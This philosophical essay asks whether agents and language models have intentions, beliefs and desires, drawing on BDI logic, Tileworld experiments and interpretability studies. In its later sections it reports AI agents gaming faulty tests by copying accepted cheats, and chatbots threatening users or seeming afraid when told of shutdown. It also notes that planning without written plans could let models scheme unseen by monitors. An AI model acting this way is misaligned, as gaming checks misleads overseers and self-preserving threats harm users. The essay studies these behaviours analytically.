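An engineer could run a version of this test on a program by making two copies with the same beliefs and goals, and letting only one choose a route at nine. If both copies go west at ten, the earlier choice made no difference, and intention adds nothing to the explanation. If only the copy that chose goes east, it must be in a state the other isn't in. Someone who reduces intentions to beliefs and desires could call this state a new desire to stick to the plan, but they would need other evidence of that desire. Otherwise, it would explain no more than "the strongest desire" does when we identify that desire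 from the act.

Cariani thinks it matters little to someone designing an agent whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires. Even if they do, they have a different role in the program from ordinary desires, which is reason enough to represent them separately. The reduction also matters little for much of the explanation of what an agent does. If the copy that made the earlier choice goes east because of it, we need to mention that choice to explain why, whether or not intentions consist of beliefs and desires.

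### A definition of commitment

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990) defined intention as "choice with commitment" and tried to build it, in a formal logic, from beliefs and goals. Their central idea was the persistent goal. In slightly simplified notation, an agent has a persistent goal that p if:

GOAL(later p) and BEL(not p) and [BEL(p) or BEL(never p)] comes before not-GOAL(later p).

Take p to be that the parcel is in Room 12.

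- GOAL(later p): the agent has chosen futures in which the parcel is eventually in Room 12. This is the choice.
- BEL(not p): it believes the parcel isn't there yet, so it still has something to achieve.
- The last clause is the commitment. The agent won't drop the goal until it believes either that the parcel has arrived or that it never will.

An agent that fits this definition is fanatical, since it can't drop the delivery just because nobody wants the parcel any more. Cohen and Levesque therefore added a version in which the agent may also drop the goal if it believes that a further condition, such as someone still wanting the parcel, no longer holds.

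They defined intending an action as having a persistent goal of having done it, with the agent believing just beforehand that it was about to perform the action. This excludes accidents, such as knocking the parcel through the door of Room 12 while turning round. On their account, an agent that intends an outcome also believes the outcome is possible and doesn't expect to fail to bring it about.

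Their definition of goals creates a problem. Suppose a patient wants a tooth filled and believes that the filling will hurt. The patient chooses only futures they believe possible, and every such future that includes the filling also includes the pain. The logic therefore makes the pain a goal too. This is called the side-effect problem. It would also mean that Strategic Bomber has the deaths he expects to cause as a goal, just as Terror Bomber does.

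Cohen and Levesque replied that the patient isn't committed to the pain. If the dentist offers an anaesthetic, the patient will stop expecting pain and drop it from their goals, even though they haven't yet been in pain and don't believe they never will be. So only the filling satisfies the last clause.

The definition doesn't quite support this reply, because its last clause concerns what the agent actually goes on to do. If nobody offers an anaesthetic, the patient keeps expecting the pain until the drill starts to hurt, and only then drops it as a goal. Every clause is true of the pain, so by this definition the patient had a persistent goal of being hurt. To get the right answer, we have to ask what the patient *would* have done if offered an anaesthetic, which is the kind of question Bratman asked about the bombers.

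Rao and Georgeff solved the problem differently in 1991, by treating intention as basic instead of defining it from beliefs and goals. In their logic, an agent's intentions have their own set of possible worlds, which can include worlds the agent doesn't believe possible, such as one in which the filling is painless. The patient can therefore intend the filling without intending the pain, even if they are certain it will hurt.

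A logic that treats intention as basic doesn't define what makes a state an intention, so the theorist has to add rules for how intentions behave. Rao and Georgeff described agents with different rules for when to drop an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded one gives up when it no longer has the goal. This approach gave designers different kinds of commitment to choose from, but it doesn't show that any machine has intention as a separate state.

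### Bold and cautious agents

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff (1991) tested how much commitment an agent should have. In a simplified Tileworld, where holes appear and disappear, they varied how fast the world changed and compared three kinds of agent. A "cautious" agent reconsidered its choice of hole at every clock tick, a "bold" agent reconsidered only after finishing what it was doing, and a third kind reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks.

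Cariani reports that the bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and that the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Suppose, for example, that the nearest hole is ten steps away, and that each step and each round of thinking takes one tick.

| Agent | Arrives if the hole stays | Finds out if the hole vanishes after tick 3 |
|---|---|---|
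| Cautious: thinks before every step | Tick 20 | Tick 5 |
| Intermediate: thinks once every five steps | Tick 12 | Tick 7 |
| Bold: thinks only at the start | Tick 11 | Tick 11 |

The cautious agent takes nearly twice as long to reach a hole that stays where it is, but the bold agent wastes eight steps walking to one that has disappeared. If thinking took no time, the cautious agent would arrive as soon as the others and would lose nothing by reconsidering. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, who introduced Tileworld, accepted that an agent may not need a separate mechanism for ignoring options if deliberation is extremely simple.

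The experiment shows that building intentions into an agent is useful when the agent thinks slowly and its world is fairly stable, but not that systems built in other ways have intentions. For the agents in the experiment, though, intention explains behaviour that belief and desire don't. When a better hole appears, a bold agent and a cautious one may have the same target and the same interest in points, yet the cautious agent turns towards the new hole and the bold one walks on. They differ in how readily they reconsider a choice they have already made. The experimenters varied this, so they know it is the cause.

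We could also explain the bold agent's behaviour by a rule: store a square, walk to it, then choose another. This is compatible with explaining the behaviour by intention, because the rule is what Bratman's theory would lead us to look for in a simple agent, and it describes how this agent's intention works.

### When to think again

Reconsidering by the clock is crude, because the agent may stop to think when nothing relevant has changed. Pollack and Ringuette had already tried a more selective rule, based on a design that Bratman had worked out with Pollack and David Israel. By default, their agent ignored options that conflicted with its plan. A new hole got the agent's attention only if

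points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v,

where the experimenter sets the threshold v. If v is 3 and the agent is heading for a 5-point hole, it ignores a 7-point hole but considers a 9-point one. It then deliberates in the usual way, which includes taking distances into account, and may still decide to keep its original target.

A rule like this has to take much less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. It also has to be imperfect, as Cariani points out, because a rule that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. Cariani objects that this particular rule is too closely tied to the game. Suppose an agent needs only two more points to reach its target score and is walking to a distant 5-point hole. The rule would make it ignore a 2-point hole that opened beside it. The agent could instead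 compare how desirable the two options are overall, but working that out is most of deliberation.

Martijn Schut and colleagues tried a different comparison. Their agent divides its average distance from the squares on the board by the number of holes it thinks have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is larger than the distance to its current target, it keeps going. For example, if the average distance is 6 and the target is 4 steps away, the agent carries on after one new hole, when the result is 6, but reconsiders after two, when the result is 3. Schut and colleagues presented this as reasoning about whether to reason. Cariani doubts that the description adds much, since the agent is running a simple check on its surroundings. Cariani also objects that the check ignores what the holes are worth.

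Cariani's own proposal is to compare options one feature at a time, using only features that the agent knows at little or no cost. The agent reconsiders if, for any feature i,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ,

where dᵢ measures how good an option is in that respect and τᵢ is the threshold for that feature. The 2-point hole would lose on points but could win on distance, so the agent would stop to think about it. The rule compares a new option only with an existing intention that answers the same question. A new hole therefore competes with the current target, not with a plan to recharge later.

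This rule covers more cases than the others while still requiring little computation, but Cariani says simulations are still needed to compare them. An agent with many features may find almost any new option much better in some respect, and would then reconsider nearly as often as the cautious agent.

Under all these rules, an agent will sometimes pass up an option it would have chosen if it had compared that option with its current one. Belief and desire alone do not predict this. When it happens, "it had already decided" is the correct explanation, and an engineer can confirm it by checking whether the new option got past the filter.

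### Intention-like states in language models

Nobody gave language models an intention stack or a filter, but training may have produced something similar. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams describes five features that he looked for:

- Directive function: an intention serves to bring about what it represents, so it has the same direction of fit as a desire.
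- Distality: it can concern the distant future, like an intention to retire, as well as the next moment.
- Abstraction: it can leave details open, like an intention to get a well-paid job.
- Commitment: it settles on one of several incompatible options and resists reconsideration.
- Planning: it leads to further intentions about means and rules out intentions that conflict with it.

One of his two candidates is the function vector. If a prompt lists "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model usually continues with "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found a set of activations that represents the task of giving opposites. When they added it to the activations of a model given only the word "common", the model answered "rare". These activations look a little like an intention to give opposites, and they are abstract, since they work for many different words.

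*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports a limit to this abstraction. Function vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions when the format differed, such as between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A person who intends to give the opposite of "up" has the same intention whether they say the answer or tick a box. The paper also identifies other vectors that were more stable across formats, so the state that best represents the concept may not be the one that drives the answer.

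Williams also has doubts about directive function. A function vector may be active while a model is still reading a prompt, before it produces any text, and at that stage the vector may only describe what the prompt contains. Some philosophers also think that a state's function depends on what it was selected for. A model that has only learned to predict existing text was never selected for what it writes, so on this view its function vectors may direct its output only as a side effect.

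### Choosing the rhyme first

Williams's other candidate comes from an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that chose each word as it went along would start looking for a rhyme only at the end. But the researchers found that features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. (A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers have linked to a particular concept, and Williams's "output features" are those that promote a particular output.)

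The researchers then changed these features at the line break, which changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that when the researchers inserted a feature for a different word, that word appeared in the new line in 70% of cases across 25 poems. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

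This is better evidence of a plan than the decoder provided for the maze model, because the researchers showed that the model used the inner state they had found. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning, and the couplet meets both. The inner state has to cause the later word, and it has to cause the model to prepare for that word. Being able to predict a later word from a model's activations isn't enough. If a model always counted "0, 2, 4, 6", its future words would be easy to predict, but it wouldn't need to plan. A model continuing "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is", but it would write "is" even without that representation.

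Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant". Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, consistently got these right. When the researchers switched off its features for the expected word, it became less likely to choose "an". Where a model had failed, it did much better when they made the same features five times as strong, but strengthening randomly chosen features didn't help. With couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

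Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested separately whether models have information about an upcoming rhyme and whether they use it. They gave models lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and trained probes to predict the final word of the next line from activations at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines then ended in the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, although the probes had worked in those models too.

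In those two models, the replacement worked only at "fright", the last word of the first line. The models may therefore have no separate plan for the ending and may instead use the word they have to rhyme with when they get there. The same doubt applies to Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), who changed the rhymes of many models, and the words leading up to them, by altering activations at the end of the first line. If the alteration works by making "fright" resemble another word, it changes what the model believes its task is, not its plan for carrying out the task.

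Researchers also have a practical reason to look for such plans inside models. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model could scheme without alerting the people who monitor it if it can plan without writing its plan down.

### Commitment or a fallback plan

The abstract of Williams's paper, on PhilPeople, describes the representations as intention-like in many respects but different from human intentions in important ways. He thinks the evidence is fairly strong for distality, abstraction and planning, and weakest for commitment. In the carrot poem, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and both seemed to influence the words that followed. Someone who has formed an intention has settled on one option, whereas the model seemed to lean towards several at once. As an illustration, he suggests that if the model wrote the line ten times, it might end with "rabbit" seven times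 and with something else the other three.

Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep alternatives in mind after deciding. We know plans can fail, so we often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open. On this view, "habit" might be a fallback that influences how the model writes the line without being what the model intends to write.

The reply shows that a model can be committed to one word while an alternative is active. But a fallback should take over only when something goes wrong with the original plan, so it doesn't explain why a model would sometimes end with "habit" when nothing has gone wrong. Researchers could test whether "habit" is a fallback by suppressing it at the line break and having the model finish the couplet many times. If it is, the model should end with "rabbit" about as often as before, though the words it writes earlier in the line may leave less room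 for a change of plan. If the two words are competing, "rabbit" should become more common.

Commitment depends on whether the model settles on an ending *within* one attempt and then resists changing it. Different endings on different attempts don't by themselves show a lack of commitment. A cook may choose pasta one Saturday and soup the next, and be fully committed each time.

Jacopin reports something like this in a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. Rhyming words appear in its middle layers and persist to the output, whereas in Llama 3.2 1B they appear briefly and then fade. But in both models, his experiments changed the rhyme only at the last token before the final word, and his July 2026 correction adds that the line break has no causal effect. Gemma's choice therefore has to last only while the model computes a single word, which is a very short time for a plan. Jacopin also found that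 the models resisted small changes to activations that carried a fact, while small changes to rhyme features shifted the models' attention roughly in proportion to the size of the change. An intention that resists reconsideration should behave more like the fact than the rhyme.

Even if a larger model keeps to "rabbit" once it has begun the line, the reason may be the words already written rather than a plan. Few endings other than "rabbit" make sense after "His hunger was like a starving". To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep those words but replace the activations at the line break with ones from a run that was heading for "habit". If the model still ends with "rabbit", the words are enough to explain the ending. If it writes "habit" despite the awkward sentence, the plan from the line break is still affecting what it writes.

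## Explanations of language models without beliefs and desires

The words already on the page might explain how a language model ends a couplet, even if it had no plan. Critics of BDI talk offer similar explanations of everything language models do. Some say that a model only predicts the next word or repeats what it has memorised. Others compare it to a library or an actor, or explain its behaviour by its circumstances. To compete with explanations based on beliefs and desires, each of these has to predict something that those explanations don't.

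### Predicting the next word

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) examines the argument that a language model just predicts the next word, so we don't need to mention its beliefs. Shevlin replies with a distinction from the cognitive scientist David Marr, who thought we could describe an information-processing system at three levels: what it does and why, the steps it follows, and the physical parts that carry them out. For example, people monitor whether they are too hot or too cold. They do this by comparing signals from two sets of sensors, and nerve cells in the skin send those signals. All three descriptions are true at once. In the same way, "it predicts the next word" can be true of a model that also believes Paris is in France. But this gives us no reason to attribute the belief, since we can describe a pocket calculator at all three levels too.

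Critics also argue that because language models are trained to predict words, they only repeat patterns and don't represent the world. Herrmann and Levinstein's reply that training for a task doesn't settle how a network does it also applies here. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose words a model could predict better if it understood some physics. To complete "After falling for two seconds, the stone is moving at about", the model needs a number, and calculating it may work better than remembering thousands of similar sentences. The Othello network, trained only to predict moves, came to use a representation of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein add that people also learn a great deal from statistical patterns, and nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing.

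Training explains some things that beliefs and desires don't. Shevlin describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude, under the name Claudius, run a vending machine business. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A model that learned from human writing might well say this, because people often write about where they have been and what they are wearing. Attributing to Claudius a belief that it had a body would help us predict little except more sentences of the same kind.

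### Memorisation

If a model relies on memory, it should do well on questions it has seen before and badly on slightly different ones. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a result of this kind. In the puzzle "Cheryl's birthday", Cheryl tells one friend the month of her birthday and another the day, and the solver must work out the date from what each friend says about what they know. GPT-4o and models of similar quality failed on simple variants of the puzzle. Someone who had reasoned their way to the original answer would probably manage the variants too.

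Other models go beyond what they have stored. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to do clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. At first it got every sum in its training data right and most others wrong, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and could do sums it had never seen. It then lost the memorised answers. The memorisation account therefore fitted the network at one stage of training but not at another, so researchers have to test each ability separately, using new questions.

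Memorising an answer is also compatible with believing it. Most people learned by heart that 7 × 8 = 56, and they believe it. Memorisation and belief are rival explanations only when we use the belief to predict how a model will use the information in an unfamiliar task.

### Words without perception

When we renamed the contents of the delivery robot's memory, "q7" still referred to a corridor because a sensor linked it to one. A model that handles only text has no such sensor. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model can't connect its words to the world. They imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps the cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people who exchange messages through it. If an islander invents a catapult and describes it, Bender and Koller argued, the octopus can't represent the catapult or predict how it works, because the octopus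 has never encountered anything on the islands.

Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they doubt the general argument. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing affects a model's activations, so cats indirectly affect the activations. A state may not even need to be caused by what it represents. A barometer indicates a coming storm because falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. A capable system might also form hypotheses about whatever produced the text it receives. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained networks on sequences generated by a hidden process, and the networks' activations came to match what an ideal reasoner would believe about that process.

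If Bender and Koller are right, nothing in the model is about umbrellas. The explanation "it recommended the umbrella because it believed umbrellas keep people dry" may then be false even if it predicts the recommendation. Their objection implies a difference in behaviour only if text-only models fail with unfamiliar objects such as the catapult. It is also much weaker against models that process images or control robots.

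### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Nobody explains the contents of a library book by what the library believes. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald defend this view and then raise a problem for it.

They begin their defence with the example of a page from a biography that blows into a faulty photocopier. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because it was copied from a word that the biographer used to refer to him. The copied word gets its meaning from the original, so the photocopier doesn't have to mean anything by it.

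Language models also write new sentences, so copying alone can't explain why their output has meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that picks single words at random from a text. If it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence would mean nothing, as if the wind had drawn it in sand. But a program that takes that sentence and swaps in another name might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it has a meaning because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence. A language model reliably preserves a broader feature of the text it learned from, which is that people can understand it. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that even a language model's new sentences can get their meaning from human authors.

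Invented names are a problem for the view that a model's words get their reference from its training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if GPT-4 did the task properly, nobody in its training text had called him that, so the name can't have got its reference from there. The problem is clearer if a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, since those parts did not exist before.

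Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might give the name its reference instead.

| Whose intentions | Objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers during training | Models without this training could probably do the task well enough too |
| The model's creators | One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if the name referred to someone only in the first case |
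| The user who wrote the prompt | A random text generator might produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | If a frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the next day's weather from the croak, but it would not be a word |

On a standard theory of naming, someone introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular individual. This theory can explain the invented name if the model has intentions of its own. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count the name as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as interpretationists understand them. They also have some sympathy for a reply that keeps the library view and denies that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

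That reply is plausible because the model may not have settled on anyone. Much of the description also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was executed on the same day. Researchers could stop the model after the description and ask it many times who Starlight is, restarting from that point each time. The model's activations up to that point would be the same each time, so if it sometimes answered "Robespierre" and sometimes "Saint-Just", nothing inside it had fixed who Starlight was. If it always answered "Robespierre" and gave his birthplace correctly, the model must have linked the name to him. The library view doesn't predict that link, because no earlier text contains it. But the link might be closer to a belief about who Starlight is than to an intention.

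### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then talk about what the character believes and wants without attributing to the model human characteristics it lacks. On his web page *Large Language Models*, Shanahan gives the example of a chatbot that seems afraid, or threatens the user, when the user says it will be shut down. On this view, the fear belongs to the character the chatbot is playing.

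The role-play account predicts that a model's apparent goals will change with the part it plays, so the same model might plead for its life in one conversation and readily agree to be shut down in another. We would not expect this if the model had a single set of lasting desires. Within one conversation, though, we still use what the character wants and knows to predict what it will do next, such as make a threat. That threat may also be dangerous whether the desire behind it belongs to the model or only to the character. Glessmer (2025), in a blog post, quotes a warning by Shanahan and colleagues that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a human under severe threat.

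Shevlin objects that playing a part normally requires an actor. A character on stage sounds angry because the actor intends to portray anger. If a model has no intentions, something else must explain why its characters behave believably. Perhaps the model combines pieces of human writing, much as players of the Surrealist game "exquisite corpse" write a story while each sees only a fragment of what came before. Shevlin thinks this comparison fits early models, which drifted between voices, better than current chatbots, which keep a consistent personality while they search the web and work with other agents.

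Shevlin therefore suggests treating chatbots as "minimal cognitive agents", which have belief-like and desire-like states to some degree. A state might respond to evidence as a belief does, for example, but differ from a belief in other ways. Some human beliefs are unusual in this way too. People with Capgras delusion are often firmly convinced that an impostor has replaced a relative, but do not work out who did it or why.

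Explanations based on role-play still use desires, but attribute them to the character the model is playing. If a model threatens people only when the conversation has set up a threatening character, a desire to survive helps us predict what that character will do, but is of little help in predicting what the model will do in other conversations. A desire that helped us predict how the model plays many different characters would be a better candidate for a desire of the model itself.

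Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. They suggest one reply, that each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write poetry. Another reply they suggest is that the model plays all its roles in pursuit of a single goal, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it doesn't believe. This second reply risks explaining too much, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone. It would be more convincing if it predicted which roles a model refuses to play.

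Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that roles also make it hard to find out what a model believes. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. We are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, and if it only talks, we can't compare what it says with what it does. A prompt that describes a situation might change the model's beliefs, or the model might read it as an instruction to pretend.

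Smith and colleagues describe apparent examples of both. In one, they told Google's Gemini in a prompt that it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Its reply included narration such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction. After prompts from the same collection, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again when they told it that it could stop role-playing. But when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get it to stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

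They conclude that the first Qwen prompt may really have changed what Gemini believed about itself. The test is a sensible way to tell role-play from false belief, since actors drop their roles when the play is over, while people with false beliefs go on believing them. It works less well if the model may be lying, because a committed liar would also keep to the story.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

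A much smaller change in circumstances than a new role can also transform what a model does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

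Agents working in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier work, which labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

A steady inclination to obey the rules can't explain both 7% and 94%. But a stable desire can produce different behaviour when beliefs change. The agents may have wanted their work accepted all along, and the record may have changed their beliefs about what would be accepted. A purely situational explanation could instead be that an agent produces more of whatever it sees. Both explanations fit the main result, but they predict different results in some of Vaid's other experiments.

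| Change to what the agent sees | Prediction if it wants acceptance | Prediction if it copies what it sees | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit reversed the cheat's acceptance | Less cheating | No change | 68%, compared with 96% without the line |
| No cheat, but a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted | More cheating | No change | 44%, compared with 6% without the sentence |
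| Six honest teammates whose code failed | More cheating | No change | 14%, compared with 0% with an empty record |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer has almost always rejected | Little cheating | Much cheating | 34% |

Copying can't easily explain the first three results, and a desire for acceptance can't easily explain the last. Vaid suggests that agents get a method from the record as well as permission, because it includes code that passes the faulty test. A desire to pass the test would then explain why some agents copied rejected work. But if this result is our only reason for switching from one desire to the other, we have merely fitted the desire to the behaviour and need other evidence for it.

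There is some separate evidence that the record changes what agents believe is permitted. Some agents wrote that they copied a cheat because it had been accepted, although a model's written reasoning may leave out the real cause of what it does. Vaid also trained a probe on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating was allowed). The model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels, but the margins of error overlap.

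The effect seems to be confined mainly to the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then cheated on a new problem with an empty record 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% and 32%). This fits better with Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation produces a separate agent than with a lasting change in the model's desires.

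Differences between the models must matter as well as the situation, because Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid adds that in another study an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting.

### The dispute about human character

Philosophers and psychologists have had a similar argument about people. According to Oxford Bibliographies (2013), situationism is the theory that seemingly trivial circumstances, rather than character, explain much of what people think and do. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) applies the idea to language models and mentions experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. The philosopher Gilbert Harman relied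 mainly on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which most participants were willing to give someone what they thought were increasingly severe electric shocks. *Indispensability of Character* (2001) discusses a version of Harman's view in which people of different characters do much the same thing in exactly the same situation, apart from random variation.

This must be true of copies of one model, which can differ only by chance when they receive the same input, but it is false of Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-5.6-luna in Vaid's experiments. A record of accepted cheats is also more like the experimenter's instructions in Milgram's study than the smell of cinnamon rolls, because it is relevant to what the people in charge will tolerate.

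Situationism mainly challenges the idea that people have lasting traits, such as honesty or kindness. Someone who helps a stranger after smelling cinnamon rolls may still do so because they want to help, even if they would not have wanted to an hour earlier. Vaid's results likewise count against calling gpt-5.6-luna an honest model, but what the agent believed and wanted in a particular conversation may still explain why it cheated there.

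*Errors about errors* (2002), which defends character, accepts the experimental data but argues that the situations in the experiments don't adequately test a person's traits. Other defenders of character allow traits to depend on circumstances. For gpt-5.6-luna, such a trait might be a tendency to cheat after seeing a cheat accepted, but this only restates Vaid's result. "It wants its work accepted" is a riskier claim, because it implies that the model would also exploit weak checks on other kinds of work, such as essays or accounts. Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test.

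*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) looks for tendencies that recur across tasks and distinguish one agent from another, which is the kind of evidence the riskier claim needs. The paper also reports that these tendencies shift between model generations, so a desire that explains one model's behaviour may not explain its successor's.
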